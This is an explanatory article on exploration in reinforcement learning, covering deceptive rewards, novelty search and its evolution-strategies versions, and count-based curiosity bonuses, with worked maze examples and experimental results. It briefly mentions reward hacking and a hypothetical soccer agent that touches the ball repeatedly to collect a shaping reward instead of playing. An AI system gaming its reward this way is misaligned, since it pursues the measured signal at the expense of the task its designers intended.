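# Curiosity and novelty bonuses as gradient-compatible substitutes for novelty search

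## Rewards, deceptive objectives and the need to explore

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a conversation, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. A long-standing weakness of this method is that it can only strengthen behaviour the agent has already tried, and on many tasks an agent that acts more or less at random never finds any behaviour worth strengthening.

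Two lines of research address that weakness by favouring the unfamiliar. Novelty search, which comes from evolutionary computation, drops the task's objective and selects for behaviour unlike anything seen before. Curiosity and novelty bonuses keep the task's reward and add more when the agent reaches situations that are new to it or that it failed to predict. Because a bonus is simply more reward, the usual training algorithms can use it without modification, which makes bonuses a candidate substitute for novelty search in gradient-based training.

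### Policies, episodes and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action using a rule called the policy. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, written π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a state s, the network assigns a probability π_θ(a | s) to each possible action a, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

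An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one attempt at a maze. The return is the sum of the rewards collected along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours short routes. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so a policy cannot gain by accepting a bad step now for a good one later.

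### The policy gradient

Training looks for parameters θ that make the expected return, J(θ), as high as possible. The gradient of J is the direction in which to change the parameters so that J rises fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly for an interesting environment, but an algorithm can estimate it from a batch of N sampled episodes and take a small step that way. In its simplest form the estimate is

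∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i (R_i − b) · ∇ log π_θ(actions of episode i)

The last factor is the change to the parameters that would make the actions of episode i more likely. The bracket is a number, that episode's return minus a baseline b, which is typically the average return. The update makes an episode's actions more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* derives the formula by writing the probability of an episode as the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The return of a given episode does not depend on θ either, so the algorithm never has to differentiate the reward, which enters only as a weight on the update.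 The reward can therefore be a game score, a human's rating or the error of another network.

For a related reason, subtracting a constant baseline from every episode's weight can reduce noise without changing the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy, and so does any constant multiple of it.

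Credit assignment here is crude, because every action in an episode gets the same weight whether it helped or not. Refinements count only the rewards that came after an action, or train a second network to predict the return from each state. They make the estimate less noisy, but they still rely only on rewards the agent has already encountered.

### When every episode earns the same

If all the episodes in a batch have the same return, each return equals the average, so every bracket is zero and the update is zero.

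This problem arises constantly in language-model training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model write several answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and uses the group's mean score as the baseline. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the method from the formula above and prove that a prompt contributes no signal when all its answers score the same. How often this happens depends on the prompt's difficulty. According to *ThinkPrior* (2026), if the model writes eight answers, each marked right or wrong, a prompt it solves half the time produces a mix of right and wrong answers in 99% of cases, while a prompt it solves one time in twenty produces a mix in only 34%. The share of groups without signal can also grow during training. *PAPO* (2026) recorded a rise from about 40% to 69%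 in the fraction of answers carrying no signal while training the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this rise comes from the model's success, since eight correct answers are as uninformative as eight wrong ones. Exploration is needed when all the answers are wrong, because the model has not yet found a correct answer to build on.

A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) prove that the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as the reward gets sparser, for any policy that chooses its actions with some randomness. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) describes a humanoid robot that earns reward only when a ball moves. To move the ball, the robot has to push a joystick that drives a toy crane, which can knock the ball. Most random motor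 commands do not bring the robot's arm into contact with the joystick, so it would receive no reward for a prohibitively long time.

### A goal behind a wall

A maze small enough to work through by hand shows both this problem and a worse one. The agent starts at S, the goal is G, and # marks a wall. An episode lasts at most twelve steps, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place.

```
# # # # # # # # #
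# . . . . . . . #
# . # # # # # . #
# . . S . . # G #
# # # # # # # # #
```

The only way to G is two steps west, two north, six east and two south, which uses all twelve steps. An agent that picks among the four directions at random reaches G about once in 17 million (4^12) episodes. If the reward is 1 at G and 0 everywhere else, almost every batch gives a gradient of zero.

One possible fix is to reward the agent for getting closer to G, by making the reward at the end of an episode minus the straight-line distance to G. Episodes then earn different returns. An episode that ends where it began returns −4, while ending at the east end of the corridor returns −2 and ending at the west end returns −6. Suppose that in a batch of four episodes, two end in the east, one ends where it began and one ends in the west. The average return is −3.5, and subtracting it from each return gives weights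 of +1.5, +1.5, −0.5 and −2.5. The update makes steps east more likely and steps west less likely, and after enough updates the agent walks straight to the dead end and stays there.

A larger batch of data would only confirm that moving east raises the expected return of a policy that has almost no chance of completing the long way round. For the first six steps of the correct route, the agent is farther from G than it was at the start, and it does not get closer to G than the dead end is until the eleventh. The best policy under this reward still reaches G, with a return of 0, but local improvements lead away from that policy. This is what makes an objective deceptive, and Oudeyer defines deceptive rewards in much the same way.

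In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes and scored each network by how close to the goal the robot finished. On the harder of their two maps, where dead ends lie near the goal, 3 out of 40 runs succeeded. When they instead chose each generation's parents at random, 4 runs succeeded.

Methods that follow a gradient also get stuck. In a grid maze with a small reward for collecting an apple and a larger one elsewhere, *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance* (2024) reports that all but one of the comparison methods settled for the apple. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) penalised a simulated four-legged robot for its distance from a goal behind a barrier. The barrier stopped plain evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by randomly perturbing the parameters,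 from learning to walk forward at all. A large reward at the goal does not reliably solve the problem. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) used a maze with a distance penalty at every step and 10,000 points at the exit. Its designers still regarded the maze as deceptive, which is reasonable because an agent receives the points only if it reaches the exit.

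These mazes are all deceptive by design, so they are poor evidence of how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley describe an old disagreement about this among researchers in evolutionary computation. Some thought the field overemphasized deception, while one concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging.

### Stepping stones

The agent in the small maze has no reason to stand at the west end of the corridor. Standing there is a stepping stone, an intermediate behaviour that may score badly but from which a better one can be reached. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when its victim pulls, so escaping starts with pushing the fingers further in. Oudeyer's example is a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a piece of kitchen furniture. Crawling to the furniture and stretching out an arm brings the hand closer to the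 sweets but doesn't help the baby get them. The useful stepping stones are standing up, pushing a chair and climbing on it. A baby who hasn't discovered any of these would do better to forget the sweets and play for a few months.

A designer who knows the stepping stones can reward the agent directly for reaching them, which is called reward shaping. The agent may then pursue the extra reward instead of the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions a soccer-playing agent that gets a small reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of playing. A theorem shows how to avoid changing which policy is best. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some fixed function Φ that scores states, the optimal policy stays optimal. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn that policy. For example, Φ can be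 minus the distance to G, but in the small maze this leads the agent into the dead end.

The deeper problem with shaping is that someone must know the stepping stones in advance. Lehman and Stanley argue that identifying them may be difficult or impossible for ambitious objectives, and they propose novelty as a proxy.

### Adding a bonus to the reward

The reward that defines the task is the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, is extra reward computed from the agent's own experience, such as how unfamiliar a state is. The standard recipe adds the two at every step:

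r = r_ext + β · r_int

The coefficient β sets the weight of the bonus. The return R sums the mixed reward, and the policy gradient is computed as before. Because the formula needs only the value of the reward, the bonus can be calculated in many ways. The main families use a table of visit counts, the error of a learned prediction, or a comparison with a fixed random network.

In the small maze, suppose that the west end of the corridor is unfamiliar and gives a bonus of 1, while the agent knows the other squares well and gets no bonus for them. With the bonus scaled by β = 1, the western episode in the same batch of four has a return of −5 against an average of −3.25. Its weight is −1.75, so the update still discourages going west. With β = 5, its return is −1 against an average of −2.25. Its weight is then +1.25, the highest in the batch, and the update favours the step west that the distance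 reward discouraged. As the agent visits the west end more often, the bonus there fades, ideally leaving the nearest unfamiliar squares up the passage towards G. If the bonus fades before the agent has found its way further, the distance reward draws it back to the dead end.

β is hard to choose because the right value depends on a landscape that nobody has seen yet. Cho and Tran also point out that an agent may fail to register that it has completed the task when a badly scaled or shifting bonus masks the extrinsic reward. And because the mixed reward is a different objective from the original, the policy that maximises it is not, in general, guaranteed to be the best at the task.

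### Training reward and learned goal

An agent's learned goal may differ from its reward, although people often speak of the reward as the goal, and OpenAI introduces the subject that way. In policy gradient methods, reward affects the policy only by weighting updates during training. A policy with frozen weights goes on acting when no reward or bonus is computed, and its learned goal is whatever that behaviour is directed at. If G always sits in the bottom right-hand corner during training, a policy that heads for G and a policy that heads for that corner earn identical returns, so no update can favour one over the other. If G is then moved, the two policies go to different places. (Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which the reward itself is badly specified and the agent maximises it.) An agent trained with a bonus added to the reward may walk west because that route ended at the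 goal or because unfamiliar squares used to earn a bonus, and an observer could not easily tell which inside the training maze.

Two questions about bonuses remain. The first is whether, on tasks where nobody knows the stepping stones, rewarding novelty leads a gradient-trained agent to them, as novelty search is meant to do for an evolving population. The second is whether the trained agent has come to value novelty itself, once the bonus is gone and the weights no longer change.

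## Novelty search and its gradient-following version

Evolutionary computation improves a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with random changes, called mutations. The algorithm normally ranks candidates with a fitness function, which scores how well each one does the task. Lehman and Stanley replaced that score with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already produced, and changed almost nothing else. They evolved their robot-steering networks using NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very small networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation.

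### How the algorithm works

Before the search starts, someone has to decide what counts as a difference in behaviour. That means choosing a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a network did in an episode, and a distance between descriptors. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the point where the robot ended up. The search then repeats five steps:

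1. Run each new network for one episode and record its descriptor.
2. Compare the descriptor with those of the current population and with the archive, a permanent store of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.
3. Find the k nearest neighbours and take the mean distance to them. This is the network's novelty.
4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, add the descriptor to the archive.
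5. Select the most novel networks as parents, then mutate and recombine them to produce new networks.

Written as a formula, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ_i dist(x, μ_i)

where μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to k. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.

Suppose that the archive holds three endpoints, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), that k is 2, and that distance means straight-line distance. To keep things simple, ignore the rest of the population. A robot that ends at (3,0) is 3, 2 and 3.61 away from the three endpoints. The two smallest distances are 2 and 3, so its novelty is 2.5. A robot that ends at (1,1) is 1.41, 1 and 1.41 away, which gives a novelty of about 1.21. The robot at (3,0) is therefore the preferred parent, wherever the goal happens to be. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in their maze experiments. That would make the scores 6.5 and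 1.5, in the same order.)

If (3,0) now enters the archive, a second robot that ends there has neighbours at distances 0 and 2 and scores only 1. A behaviour scores lower once the search has recorded it, so the population has to keep moving. The archive also lowers the score for returning to places the population left long ago. A small archive can be enough. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the 250 most recent entries, the search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) replaced the archive with a trained network that recognises earlier behaviour.

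The goal plays no part in selection. The program checks whether a network has reached it only to know when to stop.

### Novelty as a proxy for stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley propose rewarding every behaviour that is really different, since any of them might be a good starting point, instead of trying to identify the stepping stones in advance. Their example is a two-legged robot learning to walk. The early networks controlling it all fall over. Rewarding distance favours the network that falls farthest, which probably isn't a step towards walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once the ways of falling run out, a network can only earn more reward by staying up for a while.

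Picbreeder, a website where users breed images by picking the ones they like, provides some evidence that intermediate results need not resemble the final one. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that users bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When the same evolutionary algorithm was given that picture as its target, all 20 runs of 30,000 generations failed to reproduce it. The comparison is a bit unfair to the algorithm, because the users weren't trying to make a skull and would have published a different image if they had bred one instead. It is also stronger evidence against objectives than for novelty, since the users chose by taste.

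Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why rewarding novelty doesn't amount to exhaustive search, which would eventually find every solution but take an enormous amount of computation. First, the search takes place among behaviours, which are far fewer than networks because physics and the robot's body limit what it can do. If the descriptor is the robot's final position, all the networks that bring it to the same point count as one. Second, NEAT starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

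This reply needs the qualification in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) that treating many networks as one behaviour helps only if those networks have similar potential. Two robots might finish in the same corner of a maze, one spinning on the spot and the other following walls until it ran out of time. If the search recorded the spinning robot first, the wall-follower scores low on novelty and will probably leave no descendants, though it was much closer to a solution.

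Kistemaker and Whiteson also noticed that Lehman and Stanley had never defined a stepping stone precisely. Their own measure of potential, which comes close to a definition, is the probability that a network x has a descendant of fitness f after K generations of mutation alone. They predicted that the search would take less computation when a change of descriptor merged networks with the same potential, and experiments in an artificial problem and several mazes largely confirmed this. The measure is no use for designing a search, though, because computing it for a real task is intractable and would require knowing the fitness of every network, in which case the task would already be solved.

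### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley gave their maze robot six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the rough direction of the goal. The network controlled turning and forward motion, so it had to learn to navigate from its sensors and could not memorise a path. They compared novelty search with the distance-based fitness and random selection described earlier. Novelty and fitness both depend only on where the robot finishes, and the NEAT settings were identical. A run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, each one robot's attempt at the maze.

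| Map | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium map, where objective-based search also works, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and objective-based search about 56,000. On the hard map, novelty search's successful runs took about 35,000. The gap between novelty search and random selection on both maps is good evidence that novelty search does more than explore at random.

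It is less clear that the simple-to-complex ordering matters. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, whose networks started with random structures instead of minimal ones. Novelty alone was again fastest, while combining it with fitness gave more exact solutions.

The walking experiment is a useful complement to the hard maze because its task was not designed to be deceptive. It used a simulated robot with two legs and no torso, whose network received two inputs, one from each foot, signalling contact with the ground. An episode lasted 15 simulated seconds or until the robot fell. Fitness was the squared distance travelled, and the descriptor was the robot's position sampled once a second. Over 50 runs of each method, the robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and those evolved by fitness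 walked 2.88 metres. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. The average advantage of novelty search is much smaller here than in the hard maze.

Neither experiment shows that a search can do without knowledge of the task. A walking robot can't reach many new positions without walking farther, so seeking new positions already pushes it roughly toward the objective. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that if the descriptor in a maze were the robot's final orientation, a robot could produce every possible value by turning on the spot and never explore anything. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect fitness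 but not how. This is less knowledge than reward shaping requires.

### How much the descriptor matters

Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors on the hard maze. They first recorded the robot's position 200 times during the episode, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Performance did not drop significantly, even though the space of possible behaviours was enormous. They also tried laying a grid over the maze and treating all endpoints in the same cell as identical. With the worst grid, which had only 16 cells, the search still found solutions after about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as it needed with the full coordinates.

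Describing a robot by its distance from the goal hurt performance much more, and novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. The small maze from the previous section, where the goal G lies behind a wall, shows why. The dead end is two squares west of G. The north-east corner, which the agent passes on the correct route just before turning down to the goal, is two squares north of G. Measured by distance from the goal, the two places are the same behaviour, so once the search has recorded the dead end, reaching the corner no longer counts as new. A 16-cell grid is cruder in one sense, but it merges only neighbouring places, so places that are far apart still have descriptors that are far apart.

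When two outer walls were removed from the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot that leaves the maze can keep finding new endpoints in the empty space outside by heading off at slightly different angles, without learning anything about walls. Searching with the objective did no better, so this result isn't an argument for going back to it. But it weakens the reply to the criticism that novelty search is exhaustive search, because that reply depended on the environment keeping the number of behaviours small.

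One remedy is to set a candidate's novelty to zero unless it meets some minimal standard of performance. Lehman and Stanley proposed this too, and Kistemaker and Whiteson describe it as using knowledge of the task to shrink the behaviour space. Woolley and Stanley instead had a person pick promising behaviours on a screen, with the option of starting a short novelty search from them. In the same deceptive mazes, this was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. Novelty search evidently produces useful stepping stones along with many useless ones, and a person who can tell them apart saves most of the work.

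Even when novelty search finds a solution, it does not reward refining it. A robot that reaches the goal a little faster scores no higher unless its descriptor reflects the difference. Lehman and Stanley suggest fine-tuning promising results with an ordinary objective.

### Uniform coverage and evolvability

Later theoretical work makes the comparison with exhaustive search more precise. *Novelty search* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* analyses simplified versions of the algorithm and finds that the archive settles into an evenly spaced set of points that covers the space.

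This result partly supports the objection, since uniform random sampling is not a clever way to look for something. Sampling behaviours uniformly is still valuable because nobody can sample them directly. An algorithm can only change a network's parameters and see what the robot then does, and random changes to the parameters mostly give the same few behaviours. The result also suggests how many tries a search will need. If the goal fills a thousandth of the behaviour space, uniform sampling takes about a thousand tries on average to hit it. Removing the maze's outer walls makes the goal's share of the space tiny.

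Novelty search also favours networks that can produce offspring with many different behaviours, a capacity called evolvability. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) argued that evolvability can increase without any pressure to adapt, because lineages with more varied offspring spread faster through the space of possible forms and are more likely to found new niches. This argument is easiest to accept while part of that space is still empty. Doncieux and colleagues asked what happens once a bounded space is full.

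One study used a robot in the hard maze and a robotic arm that pushes a ball, and divided the possible final positions into 2,500 cells. It measured a network's evolvability by generating 5,000 mutated offspring and recording the share of cells they reached, called reachability, and how evenly they spread over those cells. Over 1,000 generations, both measures stayed higher under novelty search than under fitness or random selection. They were also higher than under a rule that rewarded only pushing beyond the region already explored. That rule worked at first, but after the population reached the edges of the space, it favoured networks whose offspring stayed there.

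Doncieux and colleagues attribute the effect to changes in the set of behaviours used to measure novelty. Recently visited areas become crowded and lose their novelty, so selection again favours areas that the population left earlier. The surviving networks are those whose offspring can jump from one area to another within a generation. To test this explanation, they stopped a search partway, replaced the population with random networks and froze the comparison set. Evolvability stayed low, whereas it soon recovered in a control run where the set kept changing.

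However, two earlier studies, one with walking robots and one with narrow mazes, found that novelty search produced less evolvable networks than fitness-based search did. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that solutions in those tasks are so fragile that most mutations ruin them, and that the maze study's population of 25 was too small, but they tested neither suggestion. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) cites work by Ferigo and colleagues, who defined evolvability in terms of fitness and concluded that it depends heavily on the algorithm and isn't a fixed property of the task.

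Evolvability describes what a network's mutated offspring do, but not whether the network itself seeks out new places when run without further change. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, addressed that question more directly. They took networks that had solved the hard maze under novelty search and measured how well they initially explored a maze they had never encountered. They concluded that the networks had acquired exploration skills that transfer to new mazes. Such skills are compatible with many learned goals besides seeking novelty.

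### Following novelty with a gradient

NEAT worked with networks of a few dozen to a few hundred connections. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) combined novelty search with evolution strategies to train networks with over a hundred thousand parameters.

Plain evolution strategies (ES) start from one parameter vector θ. The algorithm draws n random vectors ε_i from a normal distribution, runs the policy with parameters θ + σε_i for an episode each, and records the total reward f. It then updates θ:

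θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σ_i f(θ + σε_i) · ε_i

Here σ sets the size of the perturbations and α the size of the step. Perturbations that earned a lot of reward pull the parameters in their direction more strongly than the others. As in the policy gradient, the score is only a weight, so another number can take its place. NS-ES, the novelty-search version, uses the novelty N of the perturbed policy's behaviour, measured against the archive A:

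θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σ_i N(θ + σε_i, A) · ε_i

The earlier example, with archived endpoints (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2) and k = 2, can show how this works. A policy whose two parameters are the coordinates of its endpoint is now at (2,0), and the algorithm tries one step in each of the four directions. The step east leads to (3,0), which has a novelty of 2.5, and the step west leads to (1,0), which is already in the archive and scores 0.5. The steps north and south score about 1.83 each and cancel out. The sum of the steps, weighted by novelty, points due east, away from the archived endpoints. With a real policy, nobody knows how each parameter moves the endpoint, so the algorithm has to find out by trying. The humanoid robot in Conti and colleagues' experiments had a policy with about 167,000 parameters, and each update used 10,000 perturbed copies.

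The archive stays fixed during an update. Afterwards the algorithm adds the descriptor of the updated policy, but not those of the perturbed copies, which would enlarge the archive and slow down the search for neighbours. Each addition makes the policy's current behaviour less novel, so the gradient keeps changing and the process has no natural stopping point. Conti and colleagues ran NS-ES for a set number of iterations and kept the policy that had earned the most reward, although reward had no effect on the updates.

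Most of their experiments used a small population of policies with a shared archive, five for the humanoid and three for video games. At each iteration the algorithm picks one policy to update, with a probability proportional to its novelty:

P(θ^m) = N(θ^m, A) / Σ_j N(θ^j, A)

If two policies had novelties of 2.5 and 1.21, the more novel one would get about two updates in three. Conti and colleagues explain the appeal of a population with an imaginary cross-shaped maze whose four arms require swimming, climbing, walking on sand and walking on ice. A single agent would have to learn all four skills to explore the whole maze, and neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, whereas separate agents can specialise. Conti and colleagues offer this as a reason to be interested in populations, but they did not test it.

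### Mixing novelty with reward

Ignoring an informative reward is wasteful, so Conti and colleagues also built two algorithms that combine reward with novelty. One of them, NSR-ES, weights each perturbation by the average of its reward and its novelty. Since reward and novelty have different units, the algorithm first replaces each value with its rank among the perturbations.

NSRA-ES adjusts the balance during training and uses the weight

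w · f + (1 − w) · N

NSRA-ES starts at w = 1, which is plain ES. If 50 generations pass without a new best reward, w drops by 0.05, and when a new best appears, it rises by 0.05. The ratio (1 − w)/w acts as the coefficient β in a reward bonus. NSRA-ES gives novelty more weight when progress stalls, so β doesn't have to be guessed beforehand.

The first test was a simulated humanoid learning to walk on open ground, with its final position as the descriptor. Plain ES did best, but not significantly better than NSRA-ES. NS-ES earned about a quarter less reward, but it learned to walk without using the reward to choose its updates.

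Conti and colleagues then placed a three-sided enclosure just in front of the starting position and rewarded the humanoid only for the distance it travelled forward. With plain ES, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and got stuck in all ten runs. All three novelty methods did better. NSRA-ES begins by following reward alone, so its humanoid also walked into the trap at first. As its reward stagnated, the weight on novelty grew until the humanoid escaped, and NSRA-ES finished with the highest median.

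| Task (median score) | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 8098.5 | 6010.5 | 6756.9 | 7923.1 |
| Humanoid with trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1044.5 | 2329.7 | 960.0 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2978.6 | 3785.4 |
| Zaxxon | 9885.0 | 1761.9 | 6723.3 | 7303.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The trap experiment is the clearest evidence that a policy can escape a deceptive objective by following a novelty gradient, but it doesn't isolate novelty as the cause. The novelty methods used five policies, while plain ES used one. Some of the five got stuck in the trap, which made the space around it comparatively novel for the others. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of having several policies.

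They also ran the methods on twelve Atari games, five times each. The policy's only input was the screen, but the descriptor was the console's memory, recorded as 128 numbers at every time step of the episode. On Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, plain ES reached a median of 960 with a policy that dives to the bottom, shoots fish and never comes up for air. Surfacing gives up some reward immediately but allows a much longer game, so it is a good example of a stepping stone. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1044.5, because its objective did not reward shooting well, while NSR-ES reached 2329.7.

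The Seaquest result may be partly due to how Conti and colleagues measured distance. They summed the differences over time steps without correcting for length, so longer episodes tend to count as more novel. A submarine that surfaces survives longer, so this measure tends to steer the search toward survival, which was the missing step.

NSRA-ES stayed at 960 on Seaquest because w could not fall far enough during training. It could drop by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so over 200 generations it could fall no lower than 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES matched NSR-ES. Adapting the weight of novelty therefore avoids having to guess the right weight, but requires guessing how long to wait before concluding that progress has stalled.

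Across the twelve games, novelty alone beat plain ES on only two, Seaquest and Q\*bert. NSR-ES, which mixes novelty with reward, had a higher median than plain ES on all five games where plain ES had stopped improving early, but did worse on most of the others, including Zaxxon. On Frostbite, novelty alone scored less than reward alone, but the two together scored about eight times as much as reward alone. So novelty helps in these games mostly by redirecting a search that also follows the reward. A more recent method, from *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), gives similar evidence. It runs novelty search on several tasks at once and passes candidates between them. It covered more behaviours than the single-task and multitask methods it was compared with, and showed additional benefits on problems with deceptive objectives.

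All four methods had a median score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to do many things right before earning any points. For comparison, Conti and colleagues list an agent trained with a bonus for rarely visited states, which averaged 142.5, still a very low score. Memory contents can differ in countless ways unrelated to progress in the game, and when the reward is always zero, combining it with novelty can't help separate the useful differences from the rest.

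### Larger networks

Lorenc (2025), in *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, tried NS-ES and NSR-ES on a Decision Transformer, a policy built like a language model that chooses each action based on recent observations and actions and a target return. It had about 825,000 parameters, five times as many as the ordinary network Lorenc used for comparison, but still tiny by language-model standards. Lorenc ran each method ten times on the task of the humanoid on open ground.

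NS-ES made some progress with the transformer, but much later in training than with the smaller network, even though Lorenc quadrupled the number of perturbations. Lorenc concluded that novelty alone can train larger models given a good descriptor and "an ungodly amount of computing power". NSR-ES did far better. Its transformers walked about as far as those trained by plain ES, but took roughly three times the computation to train. Since this humanoid faced no trap, the experiment measures how much computation novelty adds at this size, but can't show whether novelty still helps a larger network escape a dead end.

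Lorenc also tried to save time by first training the transformer to imitate a smaller network that could already walk, but this made the results worse. With NS-ES, the pretrained transformers showed no progress during training, and with NSR-ES they sometimes failed to learn. Lorenc suspects this happened because the archive started empty, so simple behaviours that the smaller network had already outgrown counted as new again and the search put its effort into rediscovering them. Lorenc proposes carrying over the smaller network's archive along with its behaviour, but has not tried it.

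Evolution strategies reduce each episode to a single number. Conti and colleagues expected novelty search to be fairly easy to combine with policy gradients too, and an episode's novelty can indeed replace its return as the weight on the policy gradient update. But every action in the episode would then receive the same credit, even those taken after the agent had reached the new place, and someone would still have to choose a descriptor to summarize the episode. If the algorithm instead scores each state's novelty when the agent reaches it, it can credit the actions that led there, and it needs no episode summary.

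## Bonuses based on how often a state has been visited

The simplest way to score a state's novelty is to count the agent's visits to it. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry N(s) for each state, adds 1 to the entry at every visit, and pays the bonus

β / √N(s)

where β is the weight of the bonus in the mixed reward. The bonus falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The table gives its value for β = 1, next to a bonus that shrinks in proportion to the count itself.

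| Visits N | 1/√N | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

### Optimism about rarely tried actions

The bonus uses a square root because the average of n independent samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. An agent therefore knows an action's average payoff about ten times as precisely after 100 tries as after one. With a suitable β, adding β/√n to the estimate gives the highest payoff that is still plausible given the evidence. An agent that picks the action with the highest total follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

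Suppose one slot machine has paid 0.6 on average over 100 pulls and another has paid 0.4 over 4 pulls. With β = 1, the first scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent pulls the second. If that machine really does pay 0.4, its score drops below 0.7 by the twelfth pull and the agent goes back to the first, having wasted eight pulls. If the low average was bad luck, the agent learns this from the extra pulls. An agent that compared only the averages would never have pulled the second machine again.

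Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this reasoning to tasks with many states. Their algorithm counts each pair of state and action and estimates from experience what the pair pays and where it leads. It then plans the best course through an imagined world in which every pair pays its estimated reward plus β/√N(s, a). They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls more than ε short of the best possible one on only a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for |S| states and |A| actions is

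|S|² |A| / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

In the proof, a state-action pair counts as known once the agent has tried it often enough to estimate it accurately. At any moment, the agent's plan either stays among known pairs or has a fair chance of reaching an unknown one. In the first case, the plan's predicted return is about right, and because the bonus makes the agent overestimate returns, the plan that looks best must be nearly as good as the true best. In the second case, the agent may do badly, but each visit to an unknown pair brings it closer to being known, and the number of pairs is finite.

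The limit is far too loose to use as a prediction. For the small maze from the first section, with 15 squares, four actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10^18 steps, whereas random wandering finds the goal about once in 17 million episodes. The limit is useful because it grows slowly. Doubling the number of squares multiplies it by four, while doubling the length of the only route raises the wait for random wandering to about 280 trillion episodes.

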